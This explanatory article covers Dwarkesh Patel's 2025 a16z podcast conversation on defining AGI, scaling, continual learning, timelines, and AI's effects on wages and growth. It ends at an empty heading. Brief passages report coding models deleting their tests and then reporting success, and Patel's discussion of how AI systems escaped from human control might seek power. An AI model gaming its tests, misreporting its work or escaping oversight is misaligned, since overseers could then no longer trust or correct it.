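# Dwarkesh Patel on the a16z Podcast with Erik Torenberg and Noah Smith (August 2025)

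## What is this episode, and what does Patel bring to it?

*Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* is an August 4, 2025 episode of the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Erik Torenberg, a partner at the firm, hosts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economics writer Noah Smith. The three discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. They cover what would count as AGI, how soon it might come, and how it would affect jobs, growth and the balance of power between states.

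The audio version of the conversation runs about 61 minutes and the YouTube video about 70. Smith and Torenberg rereleased it on their podcast Econ 102 on August 15, 2025, under the title "AGI Thought Experiment". a16z's episode page has a summary but no transcript, so the sources for what the three speakers said are the firm's show notes and the timed quotations on pages such as CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*.

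In the show notes a16z gives these subjects, in this order. The times run past 61 minutes, so they fit the video.

| Starts at | Subject | Minutes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:33 | Defining AGI | 2 |
| 2:38 | Human and AI capabilities compared | 4 |
| 7:00 | AI replacing jobs and shifting employment | 8 |
| 15:00 | Economic growth after AGI | 2 |
| 17:15 | Consumer demand in an AI-driven economy | 14 |
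| 31:00 | Redistribution and universal basic income | 1 |
| 31:58 | Human roles and the meaning of work | 9 |
| 41:21 | Technology, society and the human future | 4 |
| 45:43 | AGI timelines | 8 |
| 54:04 | The difficulty of predicting AI's path | 4 |
| 57:37 | Nationalization, geopolitics and the global AI race | 10 |
| 1:07:10 | Brand and network effects | 2 |
| 1:09:31 | Final thoughts | – |

Work, growth and income take up about half of the video. Forecasting, probably the topic Patel is best known for arguing about, takes up around 12 minutes.

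### The speakers and their interests

Smith did a PhD in economics and writes the newsletter Noahpinion. He had been on the a16z Podcast before, in *Adjusting to Trade… and Innovation*, discussing trade, technology and jobs with the economist Russ Roberts.

Patel came to AI by interviewing people about it. He started his podcast as a student at the University of Texas at Austin and often recorded from his bedroom, according to the American Affairs review *Between Hype and History* (2026). He called the show The Lunar Society, and his first guests were economists at George Mason University. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, he increasingly covered AI. Within a few months he had interviewed OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. His YouTube channel grew from tens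 of thousands of subscribers at the start of 2024 to a million in the fall of 2025, according to Arena's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence* (2025).

Patel prepares for his interviews at length. In *AMA* (2025), a question-and-answer episode with his friends Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, he said that he chooses guests mainly by asking whether he wants to spend one to two weeks reading everything they have written. He also told them that much of what comes out on the podcast starts with ideas that they and a few others give him in a group chat and in person. Bricken and Douglas are researchers at Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models). These friendships give Patel good access, and they also mean that lab employees have had a fair amount of influence on how he thinks.

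a16z invests in AI companies. In the show notes the firm warns that it "may maintain investments in the companies discussed" and tells listeners not to treat the episode as investment advice. An investor in AI gains when people believe that AI will be worth a great deal, which is a reason to watch how the host frames the questions. It isn't a reason to dismiss what the guests answer, since neither of them works for the firm.

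Patel has his own financial stake, though, in whether AI will replace workers, the main subject of the a16z episode. In his notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), he disclosed that he is an angel investor in Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated work environments for training AI and aims to automate all work. Douglas and Jeff Dean of Google are also investors, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*. Patel has never worked for an AI lab, as the American Affairs reviewer writes, but the reviewer's conclusion that he is therefore free of financial conflicts of interest seems too generous.

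### What scaling is

Most of what Patel says about AI rests on the idea of scaling, which means improving AI models by training them with more computing power (compute) and more data. He explained it at length in *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), an interview on Bankless' podcast Limitless that came out three weeks before the a16z episode. By the estimates he cited, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Nine years of growth at that rate would increase compute about 260,000 times, which fits his remark that labs now use hundreds of thousands of times more compute than in the early 2010s.

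A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the "loss" measures how far off its predictions are. The compute a training run takes depends on the amount of data and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Researchers found that the loss falls so smoothly as compute goes up that they can forecast a bigger model's loss before training it. OpenAI and DeepMind published these "scaling laws" between 2020 and 2022.

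The idea that a lower loss leads to useful skills is an inference. The training text includes scientific papers and huge amounts of computer code, and a model that predicts the next line of a program very well must have learned some programming. Patel said that people were still denying this a year or two earlier, and that it turned out to be true.

The returns diminish, however. Patel compared the curve to a "sideways J" because each further gain in intelligence or usefulness takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Fourfold growth therefore cannot go on for long. He expected the labs to run into limits by 2028, or 2030 at the latest, in energy, the capacity of the most advanced chip factories, and even the share of GDP that a country could put into training.

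Second, by mid-2025 the labs were changing what they scaled. OpenAI had scaled GPT-4.5 the old way, by pre-training it on more text, and then withdrew it. Patel took this as evidence that pre-training was levelling off. The newer gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts maths and coding problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. He said this had only recently become workable because a model must solve some of the problems before there is anything to reward.

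### The Scaling Era

a16z's description of the episode does not mention Patel's book, but the book is the best guide to what he had heard before he sat down with Smith and Torenberg. *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025* is by Patel with Gavin Leech, formerly head of research at his podcast. Stripe Press published it in digital form first and in print in October 2025. The interviewees include three lab leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, along with researchers such as Sutskever and economists such as Tyler Cowen.

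Patel and Leech cut up the podcast transcripts and rearranged them by topic. The eight chapters cover scaling, evaluations, the internals of models, safety, inputs (compute, energy and data), impact, a possible "explosion" in AI progress, and timelines. Each opens with a summary by Patel, followed by excerpts from about a dozen conversations, with definitions in the margins. Most of the material had already been on the podcast, but the book also includes a new interview with Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of Anthropic.

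The arrangement puts disagreements next to each other. One is about why scaling works at all. Amodei says "we still don't know", while Kaplan tries a mathematical explanation based on the geometry of data. Carl Shulman, an adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy, looks to biology, where something similar may have happened as primate brains grew. Patel ended up agreeing with Amodei. He told Bankless that he had asked a great many researchers this exact question, and said, "I don't think we understand".

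People have extrapolated from scaling without knowing why it works. Kaplan estimated that training an AGI would take 10^29 or 10^30 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps), against about 10^25 for the largest models at the time. He thought the labs would get there by 2030, and gave a 10 to 30% chance that he was "just kind of nuts". At Patel's figure of fourfold growth a year, that increase of 10,000 to 100,000 times would take between six and a half and eight and a half years. Counting from November 2024, when the book's material ends, the labs would get there in roughly 2031 to 2033. Getting there by the end of 2030 would take growth of about five to seven times a year. So if Kaplan is right about the size of the run and Patel is right about the limits on energy and chips, scaling alone won't reach AGI.

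Amodei was more optimistic about timing. In August 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he told Patel that models could reach the level of a generally well-educated human in "two or three years". The a16z episode came out two years later, at the early end of that range. Patel asked him what would explain scaling stalling before then. Amodei said the labs could run out of data, though he didn't expect them to.

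The last chapter collects the interviewees' dates for AGI, which run from 2025 to 2040, though some people declined to give one. Patel and Leech point out in a footnote that each interviewee defines AGI differently, which makes the range hard to interpret. Two people who expect the same technology could give dates ten years apart because only one of them includes working robots in the definition.

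Patel heard a wider range of views in the spring of 2025, too late for the book. He interviewed the blogger Scott Alexander and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo about AI 2027, their scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress runs away within about two years. Soon afterwards he spoke to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, who put AGI in 2045 or later and do not find such a runaway plausible. A person's date for AGI is a poor guide to how much they think it will change. Erdil and Besiroglu are convinced that the economy will eventually double every year or two, while Cowen, in the book, does not expect explosive growth because he thinks bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy will absorb the gains.

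### What they told him about risk

The disagreement over danger is at least as wide. Yudkowsky spoke to Patel in 2023, just after writing an article in *Time* magazine that called for a moratorium on further AI training runs. He said he had thought governments were very unlikely to agree to one, but wrote the article after friends told him that people outside the tech industry might be more receptive. Patel and Shulman discussed how AI systems that had escaped human control might try to gain power. Patel asked whether these systems would at first depend on complex global supply chains, and whether people could use that dependence to stop them.

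Amodei's interview covered two dangers that are easy to confuse. Misuse is when a person uses a capable model for bioterrorism or cyberattacks. Misalignment is when the AI system itself pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. A company could fix either one and still have the other. Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that the whole framing of "alignment" is wrong.

By July 2025 Patel had an example of misalignment from ordinary programming. Coding models sometimes delete the tests their code is supposed to pass, then report success. He attributed this to a badly designed training exercise that had rewarded a model for doing it. He argued that training on text written by people conveys human morals, which a reward for passing tests does not, and that the labs were moving their compute from the first kind of training to the second. He said some of the scarier headlines came from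 experiments in which researchers had more or less told the model to behave badly, but he still found the evidence "on net" quite alarming.

The reviewer for American Affairs calls the book "a community talking to itself". It includes nothing from Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, who considers large language models a dead end, or from Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling. François Chollet, who created a well-known reasoning test called ARC-AGI, is the book's main dissenter on whether the models are really intelligent. The complaint seems fair, and the choice of people probably makes the book's predicted dates earlier. But they disagree about so much that it would be odd to say the book presents a single view.

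Patel told Bankless that trying to use AI models in his own work had taught him more about when AGI will come than any of his guests had. He said he had spent about a hundred hours trying to get the models to tidy his transcripts, find clips to post and help write essays.

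## How close did Patel think AGI was, and what did he say was missing?

Early in the episode, Patel gave two definitions of AGI, which CEOInterviews quotes in full. His "ultimate" definition is AI that can do about 98% of jobs at least as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person. For near-term debates, he preferred a less demanding one: AI that can automate 95% of white-collar work. He saw a clear path to that, whereas robotics is slower and physical work involves many unusual tasks.

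The two thresholds are far apart. Patel guessed on the podcast Triggernometry that maybe 40% of people do work a computer could do. If that is right, an AI could meet the white-collar threshold while doing the work of only about 38% of people.

He gave Bankless two possible reasons why robots lag behind. One is Moravec's paradox, the idea that the things people find effortless are the hardest to engineer, because movement had far longer to evolve than reasoning. The other is that programmers have put a huge amount of code online, while nobody has a similar stock of data on physical movement. The second explanation is better news for robotics, because companies can collect that data.

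Both of Patel's definitions are economic, since they count the work that AI gets done. a16z's show notes also list "cognitive" and "godlike" definitions but don't explain them. A cognitive definition would presumably depend on whether a system can think as people do, regardless of how employers use it. Tyler Cowen seems to have had something like this in mind when he called o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from spring 2025, AGI. Patel told Bankless that o3 was orders of magnitude less useful than an AGI would be. AGI had already arrived by Cowen's standard, but it was years away by Patel's white-collar test and would require robots by his 98% test.

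Patel expected superintelligence to come from what digital workers can do together, and he thought people paid too much attention to how clever a single copy might be. A company could copy its best digital worker as often as it liked, run the copies faster than any human, and merge what they learned.

Patel also worded his white-collar test in two different ways. In the episode, he described it as automating 95% of white-collar *work*, but in an essay four months later, he described it as completely automating 95% of knowledge-work *jobs*. An AI that did 95% of the tasks in every office job would pass the first version but fail the second, because every job would still need a person.

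### What a new employee learns

Patel (2025) made his argument most fully in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay he published in June. He thought the models could reason. He described giving the coding agent Claude Code a vague request and getting a working application ten minutes later, and he called what was behind it "baby general intelligence". But he thought the models lacked continual learning, the ability to learn from experience on the job and retain what they learn.

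Patel told Bankless that a new hire, however smart, isn't much use for the first three to six months because they haven't practised the work and don't understand how the business runs. Over those months they build context, look into their failures and pick up small efficiencies. Patel's editors got very good this way. They noticed what his audience responded to and what excited him, and nobody had to design a separate training exercise for each part of the job.

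A language model does a little of this within a session. When Patel co-writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad. After he rewrites one himself and shows it to the model, its next suggestions are good. But using a model does not change its parameters. What it learns from him stays in the context window, the text it can take into account at once, and is lost when the session ends. Patel compared this to working with an "amnesiac employee". He estimated that the models scored about 5 out of 10 on his transcripts, clips and essays, and he had no way to coach them to a 7.

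### Why longer prompts and more training may not fix it

Patel argued that the simplest remedy, writing better instructions, would not work. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one a page of notes on what went wrong. No student would ever learn to play. Automatic summaries have the same weakness. Claude Code condenses long sessions to save space, and Patel found that it would then undo an optimization he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for it.

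A longer context window would delay the need for summaries, but Patel thought the computation required would grow too fast. Current language models compare each token with every token before it. A text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Going from a million tokens, roughly the limit in mid-2025, to a billion would multiply the work by a million. Labs such as DeepSeek have published ways to cut this by a constant factor, but Patel said that after seven years of trying, nobody was known to have eliminated the quadratic growth. He also didn't think it would be enough to store past work in a database and have the system look up relevant passages.

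He overstated the problem, though. He told Bankless that one or two million tokens is at most about an hour of conversation. People speak at around 150 words a minute and a token is about three quarters of a word, so a million tokens is more than 80 hours of talk. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, and a transcript of someone talking the whole time would be about 12 million tokens. A window that long would take 144 times as many comparisons as a million-token one, which is expensive but far less than a million times as many. Video and screen recordings would add many more tokens. Patel's point about tacit knowledge seems stronger than his point about cost, because a longer window doesn't help with knowledge that never gets into the text.

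Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so its effects last, but someone has to build an exercise and a way to score it. Patel's editors improved without either. He considered whether a smarter model could take loose feedback and invent its own practice problems, but he thought this sounded "really hard" and wasn't sure it would work across different kinds of tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with him on this point in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Greenblatt guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning a lot from a few examples. He argued that these are differences of degree and that labs were improving on both.

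He also noted that if a model could close the gap and learn as efficiently as the best people do, using about as much computation as a brain, the labs already had enough compute to make it vastly superhuman. A human brain does perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and the largest training runs were heading for 10^27, over 3,000 times as many.

### The dates

Patel's forecasts cover several different milestones, and it is easy to mix them up.

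| When he gave it | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| In *The Scaling Era* | AGI | 60% chance by 2040 |
| June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week | Even odds by 2028 |
| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| July 2025 | AGI | Likely within a decade |
| December 2025 | AGI | "In the next decade or two" |
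| December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after first versions in 2026 |

The tax job includes tracking down receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. Patel thought AI's ability to use a computer was at the stage its language ability had reached with GPT-2, and OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also stressed how uncertain he was. He called a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome" and thought it made sense to prepare for one.

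Patel gave even odds that the main missing piece would be solved by 2032 but only a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, partly because he expected the growth of compute to end around 2030. After that, progress would depend mostly on new algorithms, and the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply. He said "It's either this decade or bust", though he added that he didn't quite mean "bust". If progress was slow, he thought the world could look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s. He also told Bankless that solving continual learning might only show that some other ability was missing.

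Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 replied that he and Patel hardly disagreed about the next three years. He expected AI that codes better than any human in early 2028, which he thought was about as hard as the tax job. Their main disagreement is about how much AI will speed up AI research. Kokotajlo put even odds on flexible learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel, because he expected AI coders to speed up the research so much that several years' worth of ideas would arrive in one.

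### Mowshowitz's replies

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was inclined to bet on earlier dates for both the taxes and the learning. His main complaint was that Patel's hundred hours of work weren't enough to know what the models could do. Training a person takes far longer. American doctors complete college, four years of medical school and around four years of residency, and in many jobs a new employee costs the firm money for years. Mowshowitz argued that a company could invest that much in one narrow AI worker, build tools for it, and have it pass anything unusual to a supervisor. Few companies would bother while the models were improving so quickly, but they would if progress stalled.

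Greenblatt also suggested easier fixes. If a few paragraphs of Patel's writing teach a model his style, Patel could start every session with examples. If Claude Code keeps removing an optimization, a comment in the code can explain why it is there. Greenblatt also thought that simple fine-tuning (a little further training) with some reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcasting problems, and that the labs just hadn't made this easy to use. These fixes probably address much of Patel's complaint, but someone still has to notice what is worth keeping, which a good employee does without being told.

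Mowshowitz was less convincing on the saxophone. He said that with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that makes a robot play it almost perfectly. He may be right, but that would be an engineering project, and Patel's point was that a child needs only lessons to learn the instrument.

They also disagreed about how quickly AI would learn to use computers. Patel's main worries were that labs have no large stock of recordings of people using computers, and that a model might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the task right. Mowshowitz replied that tax work breaks down into small steps, nearly all of them routine and easy to check, so labs can train on the steps. That makes reliability the main difficulty. If a job has 1,000 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 37%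 of such jobs, and one that manages 99.99% will finish 90%. Mowshowitz expected labs to achieve the higher reliability. He also pointed out that the standard set by human accountants is low, since his own, at a prestigious firm, once forgot to include his city tax.

Patel's other reason for caution was that simple ideas take a long time to get working. It took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, the first reasoning model, although the method looks simple in hindsight. Mowshowitz thought most of that time went into finding the idea and committing to it, and that building it took about four months once people knew it worked. That speed doesn't help much with continual learning, because nobody had found the idea yet. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the same point more modestly. He has long timelines himself, but he thought the lack of continual learning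 was the sort of limitation that lasts until someone discovers a trick.

Finally, Mowshowitz doubted that Patel's experience was typical, because Patel is exceptionally good at an unusual job and most hours of white-collar work involve much less personal taste. This seems right, and it suggests that Patel's own tasks are a poor guide to when AI will do routine white-collar work. Later in the year, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz came partly round to Patel's view. He wrote that outside coding, a lack of context and trouble with specific tasks were holding AI back more than a lack of intelligence was, though he still thought much of this could be solved quickly.

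### The December essay

Patel returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he argued against training AI for each job separately. He described a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist said her work had lately included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each lab prepares its slides differently and people make about a hundred such judgments a day, which change from one day to the next. He thought a training pipeline for every one of them would cost more than it saved.

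He also pointed to the labs' spending on simulated environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn such things on the job, he argued, the spending is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But a lab that expects human-like learning in three years can still sell a model that is good at Excel in the meantime, and Patel himself granted that it makes sense to build in common tools. The spending is evidence only that the labs didn't expect models to learn this way within months.

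Patel was also not confident that more reinforcement learning would bring steady gains, because it had no smooth public trend like the one pre-training had followed for years. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who had pieced together OpenAI's published charts and estimated that a gain the size of one GPT generation would take about a million times more compute for reinforcement learning.

All this made him cautious about the next few years, but he expected the eventual change to be explosive. In June he had written that an AI able to learn on the job might become a superintelligence "quite rapidly", because its copies would pool what they learned across the economy. In December he gave more reasons to expect a gradual build-up. Labs would release weak versions first and improve them over years. Returns would also diminish, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot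 from their work but the millionth would see little that was new.

Patel predicted that by 2030 the labs would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he would still be saying AGI needed something more. He admitted that this was moving the goalposts. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he wrote, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He had misjudged which abilities would be enough before, so he could be wrong about continual learning too, which is a reason not to put too much weight on his diagnosis.

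### The argument in late 2026

Expert opinion shifted soon after he published the essay. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, scepticism about short timelines was common in 2025, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Its podcast host, Rob Wiblin, reviewed the evidence that July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) and found it impressive but less decisive than it first looked.

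Some of what Patel said in 2025 is now out of date. He told Bankless that there was no clear case of an AI using its enormous memory to make a discovery by itself, and he took this as a sign that the models weren't very creative. By July 2026 they were making breakthroughs on famous mathematics problems and completing software tasks that take a professional a full day. A year earlier, Greenblatt had judged that they couldn't match a programmer given three hours. He blamed this mostly on their being bad agents or generally confused, and less on their trouble learning on the job. That diagnosis seems to have been right for programming.

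Patel's view of AI research is harder to judge. In December he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AGI. Wiblin's evidence included Anthropic's statement that its model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code and is a key contributor to its own improvement. Kokotajlo predicted a move in this direction, and Patel probably wouldn't count Claude as a human-like learner. But the share of code Claude writes doesn't show how much faster the research is going, and Kokotajlo's argument needs it to go several times faster.

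Patel's argument about learning on the job holds up best for messy work outside software. Wiblin described a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and he concluded that models still struggle with such complex tasks. He listed the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. Patel's tax job is messy in the same way. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, his friends at Anthropic, had expected AI to handle it by the end of 2026, and the date by which Patel gave it even odds is still two years away.

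The leaders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner than Patel did in December 2025. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to a November report by Digg. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which should include learning from experience, so he and Patel really do disagree. It is harder to tell whether Legg disagrees with Patel, because an AI could be a minimal AGI in 2027 and still be far from automating 95% of white-collar work.

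## Would AGI replace workers, and how fast would the economy grow?

AI is a substitute for workers if it takes over their work, and a complement if it makes their work more valuable. Torenberg and colleagues list which it will be as one of the episode's main debates, but their notes don't record who argued what. Patel and Smith have each set out a position elsewhere. In a Triggernometry clip quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI job displacement*, Patel said that AI companies are trying to automate everything people do. He thought people were "really overrating" how much work would stay human because customers prefer humans to do it.

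### Comparative advantage

Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage. Each task goes to whoever gives up the least other output by doing it, even if someone else is better at every task. His example, taken from economics textbooks, is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still hires him because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals. Smith thinks AI is in the venture capitalist's position, because the world has a limited amount of compute at any time and people don't need any to work.

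Suppose that an AI and a person can both write reports and teach lessons.

| | Reports per hour | Lessons per hour | Reports given up for one lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, using one hour of compute | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both, but each lesson it teaches means 2.5 fewer reports, while each lesson the person teaches means only half a report less. So as long as compute is scarce, the person should teach.

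She teaches two lessons an hour, and the AI could teach them in half an hour, so nobody will pay her more for an hour than the price of half an hour of compute. If compute rents at $40 an hour, her hourly wage can't exceed $20, and if the rent falls to $4, it can't exceed $2, even though she teaches as well as before. The argument shows that she would still have work, but not that it would pay enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* also points out that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. People still keep horses for entertainment, but there are far fewer horses than before the car.

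Smith replied to the point about cheap compute in an update to the essay, which he reposted on Noahpinion in 2026. He argued that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI, so using it for anything else would mean giving up more and more value. In his example, some amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer. A human doctor who produces only $200 would still have work, because the compute would be used for engineering.

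This works only if the last unit of compute still has a use worth $2,000. Compute goes to the most valuable uses first, so as supply grows, it spreads to less valuable ones and its price falls. The outcome depends on whether new uses appear faster than new compute. Patel discussed this in June 2026 with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch. Trammell noted that the value of a unit of computation has historically halved every 18 months, which counts against Smith's argument. Patel replied that renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out. That gives Smith some support, though a shortage could also explain three years of high prices.

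In the repost, Smith stressed that he had only ever called this outcome possible. It requires a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people, such as a shortage of chips. Energy and land are different because people need them too. Horses lost out partly because city land became too valuable to use for stables, and AI's owners could similarly bid up energy until people can't afford food. Smith thought governments would prevent this, so his optimism about jobs depends partly on policy. He now favours some legal limit on the resources data centres use.

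### What happens to wages as compute grows

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the long run. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that any kind of work can eventually be done with a finite amount of compute, and that the amount of compute grows without limit. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production. Other work, such as live performance, is "supplementary".

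In this model, AI and people end up doing some of the same tasks. If AI wrote all the reports and people taught all the lessons, the economy would have many more reports but no more lessons than before. If lessons are a bottleneck, some compute has to move into teaching. People can still teach, but they have to compete with the AI on price.

When all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

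*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the total amount of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from each unit of compute. Each worker earns *A* times the compute needed to replace them, which for the teacher is half an hour per hour worked. Before AGI, people and machines multiply each other's output. Here they simply add up. Since *Q* grows and *H* doesn't, wages stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income, now about 60%, heads towards zero.

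That could take a while. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. The combined brainpower of eight billion people is then 80,000 to 8 million times the machine total, so compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to catch up. It would take fewer doublings if AI could do a job with less computation than a brain uses.

A falling share doesn't have to mean lower pay. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI, because any group of workers could withdraw and produce things the old way. But they would need land, energy and materials, and he grants the proof fails if those are scarce. On their podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin imagined people retreating to the forest to make things from wood, only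 to find that the AI had already used the wood. Benzell still gave a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise another problem in *Discussion*, that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation, and they could be worse off when the rest of their work is automated. In the past, workers' wages have tended to fall when automation took over their most expert tasks.

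The result is very different if even one essential kind of work still requires people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through the case of a physical task that no machine can do. Suppose cognitive and physical work each account for half of income and AI does all the cognitive work. A hundredfold increase in compute would then raise both output and wages tenfold. This case is central to the dispute over whether AI is a substitute for workers or a complement to them, because AI can keep making people's work more valuable until it can do the last task the economy needs from them. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages stay high until automation passes a threshold and then fall sharply, even though people still have some tasks to do.

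In the June interview, Patel raised a practical objection to comparative advantage. Future production may run at AI speed, with AI systems communicating in forms people can't follow, and involving a person would slow everything down. Even if hiring someone looked efficient in theory, coordinating with them could cost more than their work was worth. The secretary in Smith's example is useful only because he and the venture capitalist can work together easily.

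Some work might stay human because the buyer wants a person. Imas described an experiment in which people bidding real money valued a one-off art print much more if a person had made it, but the premium shrank when there were 500 copies. He thinks doctors and tutors could benefit from this preference as well as performers. Trammell was more doubtful. He imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that people would eventually have all the horses and yogurt they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Patel's claim that people overrate this kind of work seems right as a guess about its share of the economy, but a small share of a huge economy could still pay well.

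### Why Patel expects 20% growth

Patel's growth argument assumes AI will substitute for labour. In the episode, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on economic growth*, he said the big bottleneck has been slow human population growth. He partly blamed the economic slowdown since the 1970s on population levelling off in "developing countries", probably a slip for developed ones. With AI, data centres and robots could do the work, including building more robot factories. He expected "20% growth plus" once that feedback loop is in place.

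At 20% a year, output doubles in 3.8 years and grows sixfold in a decade. At 2% it takes 35 years to double.

Normally, adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. If capital earns 40% of income, doubling the machines raises output by about 32% in a standard growth model. If the machines are also the workers, doubling them doubles output. Growth then depends on how quickly the machines produce enough to build more machines. Suppose an economy reinvests a quarter of its output and 5% of its machines wear out each year. To grow by 20% a year, each dollar of machinery must produce a dollar of output a year. Capital in rich countries produces roughly a third of that, which would give growth of about 3%. So even if machines can replace workers, 20% growth requires them to be about three times as productive as today's capital, or the economy to reinvest around three quarters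 of its output.

Restrepo's model also produces fast growth, but not runaway growth. Output grows as fast as compute, and faster if AI also does the science. In that case, if compute grows at rate *g*, output grows at *g*(1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With β at 1, compute growth of 10% a year gives output growth of 20%. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, while Patel's loop has to produce it. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing at past rates. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

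Smith told Benzell and Fradkin, in *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, that even one year of 20% growth in the next 20 years was unlikely. He said that most of what people consume is physical or depends on physical things, and that land-use rules, regulation and the need for electricity all slow construction. The hosts suggested that with returns that high, someone would buy a huge piece of land in Africa and fill it with automated factories. Smith agreed this could probably happen, though the owner would have to secure power and truck in parts. But he asked whether such a factory would build *him* a house, or get past the rules on healthcare and education.

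The arithmetic supports Smith. If a tenth of the economy grows by 50% a year and the rest by 2%, total growth is only 6.8%. The fast sector's share of spending may also shrink as its products get cheaper, which economists call the Baumol effect. Benzell replied that AI might invent extremely good medical treatments, which would make the fast sector much larger. Smith accepted that and said he didn't know what the numbers should be.

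Benzell also asked Smith why real interest rates (rates after inflation) haven't soared. The question comes from a paper by the economist Basil Halperin and co-authors. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, and no reason if they expect AI to kill everyone, so lenders should already be demanding higher rates. Smith answered that he doesn't trust any model of real interest rates. He thought share prices were better evidence and that they reflected healthy growth but not a "god machine".

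Low rates suggest that most investors don't expect explosive growth, but investors may be wrong. The falling prices Trammell describes also make rates harder to interpret. If one robot becomes 100 in a year by building copies, the return measured in robots is nearly 10,000%. If the price of a robot falls by 99% over the same year, the owner's return in dollars is zero.

I think Smith's bottlenecks are better reasons to expect a delay than a permanent limit on growth, because robots that could do all physical work would eventually build the power stations and houses. But an AI that only does office work can't close Patel's loop, so AGI under his white-collar definition could arrive years before explosive growth.

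### Who would buy the output?

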